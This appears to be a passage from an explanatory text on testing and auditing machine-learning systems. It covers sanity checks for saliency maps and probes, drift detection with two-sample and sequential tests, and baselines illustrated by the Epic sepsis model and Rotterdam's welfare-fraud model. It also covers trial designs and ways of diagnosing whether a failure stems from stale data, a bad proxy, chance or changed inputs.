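1. In the parameter test, they replaced the numbers the network had learned with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared each new map with the original.
2. In the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them until it had memorised over 95%. On new images this network could only guess. They then compared its maps with those of a properly trained network.

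A map that explains what the network learned should change greatly in both tests. GradCAM maps did change, and so did maps based on the gradient, which measures how much each pixel affects the answer. Maps from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same however much of the network the researchers randomised.

The maps need to be compared numerically as well as by eye. With two other methods, the bird remained visible after much of the network had become random, because its shape came from the photograph itself. But the maps no longer matched the earlier ones in which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it.

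The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats the parameter test as a minimum requirement for any explanation method. Researchers still use it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that randomizing the parameters of a new type of image classifier substantially changed its maps.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the idea to other methods. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "brain activity" that seemed to predict the people's emotions. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran.

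One popular way to study a language model is with a *probe*, a small classifier that tries to read some property of a text from the model's internal activity. If it succeeds, researchers may conclude that the model has learned to recognise the property. The paper proposes running the same analysis on B randomised copies of the model and calculating

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real model) / (B + 1)

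If 7 of 100 copies do as well, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is weak evidence that training made a difference. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, just under 0.05.

The researchers used probes to test whether BERT, an older language model, represents whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but on no layer were the results statistically distinguishable from those for the same layer in 100 randomised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the randomised copies. Anyone who had compared the probes only with guessing would have attributed far more of their success to BERT's training.

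If a method gives equally good results on an untrained network, those results are not evidence of what the trained network learned to do, though both networks may have the property being tested for. Words such as "awful" already reveal much about a review, and that information can survive random layers. Researchers testing whether a model represents the location of places therefore randomised the later layers but kept the learned word representations. Those representations already contained much of the geography, but the final trained layers did significantly better than the random ones.

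Passing the test doesn't prove that an explanation is correct either. Suppose a network copies its input to two components, A and B, and outputs yes if either is on. An explanation that mentions only A predicts every output, and so does one that mentions only B. Researchers have to switch A and B on and off separately to discover that either one is enough.

### Drift alarms

The simplest drift alarm compares the age of each record with a limit, which should be shorter for figures that change quickly. The alarm must use the date when somebody last observed the facts, because a spreadsheet that saves itself every night has a recent save date even if some of its figures are old.

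Age alarms cannot detect a change in people's habits. For that, statisticians use *two-sample tests*, which ask whether two sets of values could plausibly have come from the same source. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common choice. Write F(z) for the share of values that are at most z. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = maximum over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

Suppose the numbers of calls from district 6 on ten days before the booking app appeared, in order of size, were 13, 14, 15, 17, 18, 20, 21, 23, 25 and 28. On ten days afterwards they were 5, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 16, 19 and 22. The gap at several values of z is:

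| Calls (z) | Earlier days with at most z calls | Later days with at most z calls | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 50% | 50 points |
| 12 | 0% | 70% | 70 points |
| 16 | 30% | 80% | 50 points |
| 20 | 60% | 90% | 30 points |

The largest gap is 70 points, so D = 0.7. Only 1.2% of the ways to divide these 20 days into two groups of ten produce a gap at least that large, so an alarm set at the usual 5% level would go off.

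If the health service monitors all ten districts, though, false alarms become more likely. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which makes it 0.5% here. The gap in District 6 would then be too small to set off the alarm, which would take a gap of 80 points. The calculation also assumes that the days are independent. If busy days tend to follow one another, large gaps arise by chance much more often.

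A photograph contains thousands of numbers, so testers also have to choose what to compare. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tried many options on small images that they had altered in various ways, for example by rotating them, adding noise or removing some of the images in one category. The best approach overall was to run the images through an existing classifier and apply a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the probabilities it gave each category, with a Bonferroni correction. It detected these shares of the changes:

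| Number of new images | Using the classifier's probabilities | Using the raw pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 3% |
| 100 | 47% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 72% |

Anyone who already runs a classifier can use it to detect changes in the images it receives. But detection rates varied widely around the average. With 100 images, the method detected 82% of large changes and only 14% of small ones. Even with 10,000 images, it missed nearly half of the small ones.

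An alarm can also sound when nothing is wrong. In one experiment, the old photographs showed objects from one side and the new ones from the other. The test correctly found a difference, but the classifier worked just as well. Rabanser and colleagues also found a difference between the official training and test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits that people had assumed was split at random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. To separate harmful changes from harmless ones, they recommend having somebody label the new images that look least like the old ones and checking the classifier's answers on those. This still requires some correct answers, but a few can be enough.

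### Estimating accuracy under drift

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that testers cannot, in general, work out how accurate a program still is after its inputs have changed unless they have correct answers. Even if they know the old cases and the new inputs perfectly, they can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if their assumptions about the drift determine how likely each answer is for each new input.

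The calls to the clinic show why. Take the earlier figures, with 5% of people ill and 13.5 calls per 100 people, and suppose a program treats everyone who rings as ill and everyone else as healthy. It is right about 89.5% of people. Then the number of calls rises to 24 per 100. At least three explanations fit:

| What happened | Callers who are ill | People the program is right about |
|---|---|---|
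| More people ring, but callers and non-callers are each as likely to be ill as before (covariate shift) | 30% | 82% |
| Flu raises the share of people who are ill to 20% (label shift) | 67% | 88% |
| An advertisement leads more healthy people to ring (concept drift) | 17% | 79% |

The program receives identical inputs in all three cases, so the health service cannot work out from those inputs which accuracy is the true one. A method that gives the right figure for covariate shift will give the wrong one for label shift.

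Estimates can still be useful when the assumptions are reasonable. Garg and colleagues propose a method called Average Thresholded Confidence. Suppose a program was right in 80% of old cases with known answers, and its confidence was above 0.65 in 80% of those cases. If its confidence is above 0.65 in only 60% of the new cases, the method estimates that its accuracy has fallen to 60%. On various image and text collections, these estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. The method relies on the program becoming less confident as it makes more mistakes, which often happens when photographs are blurred or come from a new source. It can fail badly when an input changes meaning, as a call did after the switch to the booking app.

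## Tests against what actually happened

To find out why the clinic is getting more calls, the health service has to examine some callers to see whether they are ill. Outcomes like these can also show whether a program's decisions carry any information about need, if someone compares the program's results with what a much simpler rule would have achieved.

### A record of 200 mornings

Suppose nurses survey all ten districts every evening for 200 days and work out which had the greatest need that morning. They find that the mobile clinic went to the neediest district on 24 of those days.

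A daily lottery among ten districts would succeed on 200 × 0.1 = 20 mornings on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 4.2. The program succeeded on 24, less than one standard deviation above this average. A lottery would do at least as well about 20% of the time, so the program's record is indistinguishable from chance. The program would have needed 28 successes to bring that probability below 5%.

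This doesn't prove that the program ignores need. The record is compatible with a true success rate between about 8% and 17%, and a program with a true rate of 15% would fall short of 28 successes about three times in ten. A longer record would help. If the program kept up its 12% for 800 mornings, it would have 96 successes. A lottery would average 80, and would reach 96 or more only about 4% of the time.

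Chance is also the easiest baseline to beat. Here are some harder ones, with invented results:

| Baseline | Rule for the clinic | Successes in 200 mornings |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Draw lots | 20 on average |
| Constant answer | Always go to district 4 | 30 |
| Last known value | Go to yesterday's neediest district | 80 |
| Simple rule | Add calls to nurses' reports and pick the highest total | 100 |

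The constant answer scores 30 because district 4 is the neediest on 15% of mornings. A lottery would reach 30 only about 2% of the time, so a clinic that never leaves district 4 would pass the test against chance. To catch this, testers can shuffle the program's own destinations among the mornings and count the successes again. The clinic that never leaves district 4 gets exactly 30 in every shuffle, which shows that its successes don't depend on the facts of the day. If needs and destinations both tend to stay the same for several days, testers should instead shift the whole sequence of destinations by a few weeks, because shuffling single mornings would exaggerate the evidence.

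The last known value is often hard to improve on as a prediction. Google Flu Trends, for example, was less accurate than a projection from delayed official figures. But the comparison is fair only if the old value would have been available in time. If the nurses don't finish yesterday's survey until noon today, the clinic can't use it at eight this morning.

### Four inputs against thousands

The Fragile Families Challenge compared complex models with a simple rule on an unusually large scale (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*). The organisers used a study that had followed children born in large American cities since around 2000. They gave research teams 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age fifteen. These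 included the child's school grades, the household's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. The teams saw the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers kept back most of the rest for the final test.

The score compared each model's squared errors with those of a constant answer, the average in the training data:

R² = 1 − (model's squared error) / (constant answer's squared error)

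A perfect model has an R² of 1, and a model no better than the constant answer has an R² of 0. Of the 160 teams with valid entries, the best reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11% smaller than the constant answer's, since √0.8 is about 0.89. An R² of 0.05 means it is about 2.5% smaller.

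The organisers also fitted a standard regression with just four inputs. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth. The fourth was the same outcome, or a close proxy for it, measured at age nine. The best entries beat this model only slightly. The teams' predictions were also closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, so agreement among the teams would have been a misleading sign of accuracy.

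Nobody was using these models to make decisions, so the challenge doesn't show that a system in use had failed. The teams had only about 2,100 families to learn from, and more data might favour complex models. Six years is also a long time in a child's life. But given this result, anyone who sells a complicated system for predicting such outcomes should show how it compares with a simple rule, because otherwise a buyer can't tell what the complexity adds.

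### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, whose medical records software covers more than half of American patients, released a model that regularly calculates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic built the model from the records of three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

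The best-known independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), appeared about three years after the release. It covered 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a patient with sepsis above one without, was 0.63. *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Epic's fact sheet had given 0.76 to 0.83. Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but calls its definition, based on billing codes, imprecise.

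Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, and caught 843 of the sepsis cases. Random alerts at the same rate would have caught about 463, so the model was not strictly arbitrary, but it missed two-thirds of the cases. Among the patients with sepsis it identified, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics.

These figures also show why comparing a model with a baseline requires a suitable measure. The share of correct answers would rank a useless program above the Epic model. Because sepsis is uncommon, a program that never raised an alert would be correct for about 93% of the stays, while the Epic model was correct for about 80%.

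A later Michigan study found that the model's accuracy depended heavily on when in a patient's stay it was measured. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports an analysis of scores for 77,000 adults, taken from the hospitals' normal operations. The AUC was 0.87 over the whole stay, but 0.62 when the researchers counted only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. It was 0.53, barely better than chance, when they counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a standard test for infection in the blood. The researchers suspect that the model was picking up signs of the doctors' own suspicion, such as tests and antibiotics. A late alert of this kind is often correct but adds nothing to what the doctor already knows.

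Timing was also a problem in Houston, where two public emergency departments had used the model since December 2022. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits during 2023 and compares the model with a simulated random alert. Among patients with both an alert and sepsis, half of the model's alerts came after sepsis had begun. The model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within its six-hour window, against 1.3% for the random alert. The paper calls the improvement marginal, which seems too harsh for a more than tenfold difference, though 14.7% is still very low. Each alert correctly gave no warning for about 95% of patients without sepsis, but so will any alert that goes off for only one patient in twenty.

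Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals train on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems, beginning when each system switched to the new one. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version on 198,494 visits and stays at Mass General Brigham in 2024, before the hospitals had decided whether to use it, and hid its scores from clinicians. The main results, using the same clinical definition of sepsis, were:

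| Where | Version | Scores counted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four health systems | 1 | Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.65 to 0.84 |
| Four health systems | 2 | Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Four health systems | 2 | Also before clinicians' first order for antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| Mass General Brigham | 2 | Main result for each visit or stay | 0.89 |
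| Mass General Brigham | 2 | Before the first order for a lactate test | 0.75 |

The second version is clearly better, and most of its advantage remains when the researchers exclude scores recorded after doctors began to suspect sepsis. But it still produces many false alarms. At a setting that catches 60% of cases, staff at the four health systems would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

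The Mass General Brigham result also depends on which patients are compared. About two-thirds of the visits were to an emergency department and ended without admission. Very few of those patients had sepsis, so they are easy to rank below the seriously ill. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. Using two other common definitions of sepsis changed the overall AUC for the same scores to 0.85 and 0.94.

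### Rotterdam and the outcomes nobody sees

Hospitals eventually learn which of their patients became seriously ill, but a welfare office learns whether somebody broke the rules only if it investigates them. Its choice of whom to investigate therefore determines which outcomes it sees.

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to choose welfare recipients for investigation. The model calculated a risk score from 315 inputs, including age, command of Dutch and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Each year the city investigated roughly the 1,000 highest scorers out of about 30,000 recipients, sometimes with home visits. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and published its analysis in 2023.

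Only the city tested the model's accuracy, and it found the model 50% better than choosing people at random. An AI ethicist who looked at the results for Lighthouse Reports called them "essentially random guessing". About 21% of recipients had broken a rule, many perhaps by mistake, since the city's label covered honest errors as well as fraud. If the 50% applies to that rate, 1,000 investigations would find about 315 violations, compared with 210 if people were chosen at random. The model's output would then contain some information about violations, but the city would still have investigated about 685 people who had broken no rule.

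Rotterdam refused to release the investigation results, so Lighthouse Reports could not check the city's figure or compare error rates between groups. It could still rerun the model with people's recorded traits changed. When it changed all the inputs about Dutch language skills together, the model flagged the same people about 2.2 times as often with poor Dutch as with good Dutch. The scores therefore depended on these inputs, but without the investigation results, Lighthouse Reports could not tell whether using them improved the predictions.

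If the city had investigated only the people the model picked, it would have found 315 violations a year and not learned of nearly 6,000 others. Without a baseline, an official might have considered 315 a success, but might have thought the same of the 210 that a lottery would have found. If the city had also investigated 200 of the remaining 29,000 recipients at random, it would have found about 41 violations. That is 21%, give or take about 6 points, against 32% for the model's picks, enough to show that the model does better than chance and misses most violations.

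Rotterdam did investigate a random sample of recipients, but its training data mixed them with people selected by the model or for investigations on particular themes. About half of the people in those data had broken a rule, more than twice the rate among recipients generally. Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI*, a Dutch article on AI in local government, describes a critical 2021 report by the city's audit office and says that the city should have used data on all recipients, not just those it had re-examined. Since nobody knows the right label for people the city never investigated, the practical way to represent all recipients is to use a properly recorded random sample. In 2023 the city government told councillors that it had paused work on a successor to the model.

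Some systems are never tested, even internally. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes a scorecard that more than a hundred Dutch municipalities used over two decades to rate benefit claimants. It treated working as a taxi driver as a sign of risk, and nobody had ever validated its scores externally.

The mobile clinic has the same problem on a small scale. Every district has some ill people, so the nurses are busy wherever the van goes. If they count patients only where they park, the program's choice will look good in the records every day.

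### Checking every day without crying wolf

A single test before launch can't detect later drift, so a careful health service would keep checking. But repeated checks make false alarms more likely, just as monitoring ten districts at once does. If the service tests a fresh batch of data every week at the 5% level, a program that works as well as ever has a 93% chance of triggering at least one false alarm in a year.

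Testing the whole accumulated record each time helps, but repeated looks still raise the false alarm rate. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969), in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, calculated that a test with a nominal error rate of 5% gives a false alarm 19% of the time within ten looks and 32% within fifty, and that the probability approaches 100% as the number of looks grows.

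*Sequential tests* keep the error rate fixed however often somebody looks. One way to build such a test is to bet against the program. Suppose the clinic reached the neediest district on half of mornings at launch. The health service starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.4 after each morning when the clinic misses that district, and by 0.6 after each morning when it succeeds. If the program still succeeds half of the time, the average multiplier is

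0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1

so the score has no tendency to grow on average. A theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville then guarantees that the probability of the score ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20. The health service can look every morning for years and sound the alarm when the score reaches 20, and its chance of a false alarm over the whole period stays below 5%.

If drift reduces the program to chance, it fails on 90% of mornings. The logarithm of the score then grows by about 0.25 a morning, so the score reaches 20 after about 12 mornings. Smaller declines take much longer to detect. If the success rate falls to 40%, this bet is too aggressive for the score to grow at all. Even with the best fixed bet, which has multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8, the score takes about 150 mornings to reach 20. A long period of good service also delays the alarm. After 100 normal mornings, the first score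 has typically shrunk to about 0.0002, and it then takes about 47 mornings of chance performance to reach 20. Starting a new score every month would shorten the delay, but each new score adds a risk of a false alarm, so the health service would have to raise the threshold.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes sequential tests that ignore harmless changes. The tests calculate a range for the model's current error rate that remains valid however often somebody checks it. They raise an alarm only when the whole range is above the original error rate plus a tolerance chosen in advance. A new retirement home that changed the inputs but not the error rate would not set off the alarm. The method needs correct answers for at least some cases, though these may arrive late.

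*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a related betting test that adapts to mild changes in the inputs. It remains sensitive to changes the model can't easily adapt to, such as inputs unlike anything in the training data or a new relation between inputs and outcomes. Neither method can detect that a model was trained to predict the wrong outcome, such as cost instead of illness.

### Results that arrive late

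When outcomes take months or years to arrive, the first ones can be unrepresentative. Suppose a lender's program approves 100 one-year loans, and ten borrowers will eventually default, four of them in the first three months. After three months, the only final outcomes are those four defaults, because nobody has had time to repay in full. If the lender counted only completed cases, the program would appear to have been wrong every time.

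The lender can avoid this by tracking all loans made in the same month for the same length of time. After three months, it reports four defaults out of 100 and can compare that figure with the three-month figures for earlier groups. But this is only an early indication of the final result, which reflects the program as it was a year earlier.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A correct warning can look like a mistake if somebody acts on it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients will develop sepsis unless doctors treat them early. A model flags 150 patients, including 80 of those 100. The apparent quality of its alerts depends on how well the treatment works:

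| Cases that treatment after an alert prevents | Patients who develop sepsis | Alerts followed by sepsis | Share of sepsis cases that the model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 of 150 (53%) | 80% |
| Half | 60 | 40 of 150 (27%) | 67% |
| Three-quarters | 40 | 20 of 150 (13%) | 50% |
| All | 20 | 0 of 150 (0%) | 0% |

The model is the same in every row. In the last row, its alerts have prevented sepsis in 80 people, but its record consists of 150 false alarms and 20 missed cases. Retraining the model on this record would lead it to classify patients like those 80 as safe.

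Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. The usual clinical definition of sepsis requires a suspected infection, which researchers infer from orders for cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, that patient may count as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 study that this could have inflated their results. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch to the new version, which makes a large effect less likely. But all four health systems had used the old version's alerts, so their earlier rates do not show what the rate would be without alerts.

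### Hiding some warnings on purpose

Dutta and colleagues avoided both distortions by hiding the scores, so the model could not influence treatment. A silent test like this measures accuracy but doesn't show whether alerts would help anybody.

Random assignment can measure both how often alerts are correct and how many cases they prevent. Suppose the hospital shows the alerts for 75 of the 150 flagged patients, chosen at random, and hides them for the other 75. If treatment prevents half of the cases, about 40 patients in the hidden group develop sepsis, compared with 20 in the group whose alerts are shown. About 53% of alerts are then correct without intervention, and showing them prevents about 20 cases. A hospital that already trusts its alerts may refuse to hide them, which is why the four health systems in the 2026 study did not run both versions silently. The best time for such a trial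 is before anyone relies on the system.

Doctors who see alerts for some patients may also watch others more closely, which would make the two groups harder to compare. Researchers can avoid this by assigning alerts to whole wards instead of individual patients. In a *stepped-wedge* trial, every ward starts without alerts, and researchers randomly choose the order in which wards switch them on. All wards eventually get the alerts, but until then researchers can compare wards with and without them in the same month. If they only compared results before and after the switch, they could mistake the end of a flu season for a benefit of the alerts.

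*Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* sets out a trial of this kind in five Saudi hospitals. The alert rule gave one point each for low blood pressure, fast breathing and reduced alertness, and went off at two points. Arabi and colleagues (2024) reported in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* that, after statistical adjustment, deaths in hospital within 90 days were about 15% lower with the alert than without it. The trial didn't compare this rule with a complex model, but sellers of complex models can use the reduction in deaths as a baseline for their own products.

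A system may be more or less beneficial than its accuracy suggests. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which advising guided by student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. It also cites a study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts, which suggested little or no effect on students, though the evidence is weaker because the study was observational. In another trial it mentions, researchers randomly gave some caseworkers a tool that recommended programmes for unemployed people, and the caseworkers largely ignored it. Such a trial would find little benefit even if every recommendation were right, so researchers also need to record whether caseworkers followed the advice.

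## Finding which fault is at work

A record of outcomes may show that the mobile clinic does no better than a lottery, but not why. The health service needs to know the cause before it can repair anything. Depending on the fault, it may have to choose another measure of need, give the program a useful reward, update the data, or train more versions and average them. One test seldom identifies the cause, but several together usually do.

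### What each cause looks like

The table gives the typical result of four tests for each cause. The bottom row lists the causes that a test cannot tell apart.

| Cause | Replay | Substitution in today's file | Retraining with new seeds | Agreement with proxy and target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimising a proxy | Same decision | Decision follows the proxy | Versions agree | High with the proxy, lower with the target |
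| Uninformative reward | Usually the same decision | No fixed pattern; often no effect | Versions disagree on many cases | Near chance with both |
| Outdated data | Same decision | No effect if the program reads another file | Versions agree | Low with today's values, high with older ones |
| Chance | Changes only if the program draws random numbers while running | Decision follows the inputs, except in close cases | Versions disagree, mostly on close cases | Fairly high with both |
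| **Same result** | Every cause, if the chance was in training | Outdated data and uninformative reward | Proxy and outdated data; uninformative reward and chance | Outdated data and uninformative reward, if testers use only today's values |

When retrained versions disagree, either the cases they disagree on are close or the training reward was uninformative. Success rates help to tell which, because versions that differ only on close cases can all do well overall, while versions trained without an informative reward do no better than a trivial rule.

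The table has exceptions. Training without an informative reward can produce the same habit every time if the learner already tended toward it, as Staddon and Simmelhag's pigeons did. A program that reads current data but learned its rule years ago looks like a program with a bad proxy.

### The clinic with an old table

The figures in this example are invented. Over 200 mornings, the clinic went to the neediest district 24 times, when random choice would average 20. Testers replay 20 of those mornings on a copy of the program, 30 times each, and the destination never changes. They then fill the morning's file with random values 50 times, and the copy still picks the same district.

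Either the program ignores its data or it reads some other file. The log shows that the clinic visited all ten districts, so the program has not simply settled on one of them. The testers compare its destinations with the nurses' surveys of need from earlier dates:

| Survey used for the comparison | Matches in 200 mornings |
|---|---|
| Same day | 24 |
| 29 days earlier | 61 |
| 30 days earlier | 142 |
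| 31 days earlier | 60 |
| 60 days earlier | 19 |

Even somebody who tried 60 different dates would not find 142 matches by luck. The counts at 29 and 31 days are high only because the neediest district often stays the same from one day to the next.

The program is therefore reading a table of figures that are 30 days old. Something, perhaps an archive, must be refilling the table every day, because a table that never changed would send the clinic to the same place every morning. The testers find such an archive, and when they shuffle its values, the destination changes accordingly. Five versions trained with new seeds also agree on 190 of the 200 mornings, so luck in training is an unlikely cause.

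The rule is good, since it found the neediest district 71% of the time for the day its data described. The health service should connect the program to the current file and leave the rule alone. Retraining the program on month-old calls paired with today's need could make matters worse, because the calls would show almost no relation to need, and the program might then send the clinic to district 4 every day.

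### The clinic with a bad proxy

Now suppose instead that replays and retrained versions still agree, but when the testers shuffle the call counts in today's file, the clinic always goes to whichever district has the highest count. Its destinations match the district with the most calls on 196 of 200 mornings and the neediest district on only 58. No earlier survey gives a better match. The program reads the right file and uses the call counts to choose a district, but they are a poor measure of need.

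The calls may have been a poor guide from the start, or people's habits may have changed. All four tests give the same results in either case, so the testers need a record from the time of the launch. If the busiest district at that time was also the neediest on 130 of 200 mornings, something has changed since. For example, families may have switched to the booking app, in which case adding the app's bookings may be enough to fix the fault. If the figure was already 58 at the launch, the designers chose a bad measure.

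Faults can also occur together. If this program read month-old calls as well, its destinations would match neither today's need nor today's calls. Connecting it to the current file would raise its successes only from about 20 to 58, so testers should repeat the tests after each repair.

### Preserving and rebuilding the system

Investigators can run these tests only if the evidence still exists. A practitioners' guide on Mondaq, a website for professional advice, treats preserving it as an immediate priority. Investigators should consider saving the source code, the computing environment and its settings, the reference data and its update history, past inputs and outputs, records of changes, and old test results. The update history matters in the clinic's case because, without an archive, each night's table would overwrite the last and nobody could later prove what the program read on 3 March.

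The investigators then build a working copy, or *sandbox*, for safe experiments. They check the copy by giving it historical inputs and comparing its outputs with the historical ones. In one regulatory investigation, according to the guide, this took a significant amount of time. The check matters because a copy of the dispatch program connected to the current file would work well, and only a comparison with the log would reveal that the real program had sent the clinic somewhere else.

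The guide describes three ways to find the fault:

- Reviewers read the code line by line. In the clinic's case, they might notice the name of the archive within an hour, but a reader cannot anticipate every input that the program will meet in use.
- Testers give the program unusual or previously troublesome inputs and examine its outputs. This shows how it behaves in practice, though they usually have to read some of the code to learn why.
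- For a very complex system, another team builds a *challenger model*, an independent program that does part of the same job. Where the two programs disagree, the investigators know where to look.

This advice is for conventional programs. Reading a trained model's code reveals less, because most of its decision rule is in the numbers it learned.

Finally, the investigators run past inputs through a corrected version to measure how much harm the fault did. The guide calls this a *lookback*. For the clinic, it would show about 142 successful mornings instead of 24. A fault matters much less if the only inputs it affects never occurred. If the system is still in use, its owner also needs a temporary fix, such as having a dispatcher phone the nurses every morning.

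### Dividing a fall in accuracy between causes

A program's accuracy can fall because its inputs have changed, because the relation between inputs and target has changed, or both. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a method for working out how much each change contributed.

Suppose a program judges which callers need a visit. At launch, 80% of callers were under 65, and now 20% are. The program's error rate has risen from 10% to 20% for callers under 65 and has stayed at 30% for older callers. Its overall error rate has doubled from 14% to 28%.

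To separate the causes, the method uses an artificial mix of callers that contains people common in both periods. If a type of caller has a share p of the old calls and q of the new ones, its weight in the shared mix is proportional to

pq / (p + q)

Both age groups get 0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.16, so each makes up half of the mix. The calculation then changes one thing at a time:

| Callers | Error rates used | Overall error | Increase | Cause of the increase |
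|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old mix, 80% under 65 | Old | 14% | – | – |
| Shared mix, 50% under 65 | Old | 20% | 6 points | Changed inputs |
| Shared mix, 50% under 65 | New | 25% | 5 points | Changed relation |
| New mix, 20% under 65 | New | 28% | 3 points | Changed inputs |

The changed inputs therefore account for 9 of the 14 points. When there are many inputs, investigators cannot list every type of caller. Cai and colleagues instead train a classifier to tell old records from new ones, and give the most weight to records it cannot identify as old or new.

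The two rows for changed inputs suggest different repairs. A large increase in the first step means difficult but familiar cases have become more common, so giving those cases more weight in training may help. A large increase in the last step means the program does badly on cases it rarely saw in training, so somebody has to collect more of them. If the relation has changed, the program may need newly labelled data or an input it lacks.

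The researchers tried the method on census data. A model trained in West Virginia to predict whether people had jobs was right 70% of the time there but 61% of the time in Maryland. The method attributed much of the fall to a change in how the model's inputs related to employment. The researchers had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and is higher in Maryland. When they added it and retrained the model on West Virginians, it was right 70% of the time in Maryland.

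They also trained a model only on people aged 25 or under. The method identified unfamiliar inputs as the fault, and collecting data on all ages raised accuracy in the general population from 66% to 73%. In another version, the training data merely over-represented young people, and reweighting it was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

The method requires correct answers for some of the new cases, though fewer than training a new model would. Its result also depends on which inputs are included. In Maryland, for example, the apparent "changed relation" was largely due to a missing column.

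Faulty input data can also look like a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which customers will leave. Customers who listen less are more likely to leave. Suppose a fault in matching customers to their listening records sets the recorded activity of half the customers to zero. Many customers with a recorded zero are now keen listeners who will stay, so recorded activity predicts departures less well. The customers' behaviour has not changed, so the company should repair the records instead of retraining the model.

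Leest and colleagues simulated this fault and compared two ways of estimating the model's current F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The method that assumes the customers have changed was off by 0.01 when they had, but by 0.16 when the records were broken, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change. The method that assumes the records have changed was off by 0.05 when they were broken and by 0.41 when the customers had changed. When both changes happened together, both methods did worse than assuming no change.

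It is impossible to tell from the inputs alone which assumption is right. Leest and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the steps that produce the data, for example by recording whether each customer was matched and how old each table is. The health service could have found its archive the same way, without a survey of need.

### Bad information or an unreliable system

The diagnosis also affects who should answer for a failure. Santoro's essay *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) distinguishes imperfect information from imperfect systems. His example of imperfect information is the strike on the school in Minab, because a person consulting the outdated database would have reached the same wrong conclusion. Responsibility then lies with the people who maintain and verify the data, and the remedy is better checks and more frequent updates. When the system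 itself is imperfect and behaves in ways its designers did not anticipate, responsibility lies with those who designed, tested and approved it. The remedy is more research and testing, or a decision not to use the technology for that purpose yet.

Investigators can avoid wasted repairs by finding out whether the fault lies in the data or in the system. A more accurate targeting model would not correct an outdated database entry. If a program's decisions change with the random seed, cleaning the database would not make them consistent. To locate the fault, investigators can give the same system correct data and see whether its decision improves. They can also give the original data to a careful person and see whether that person decides better.

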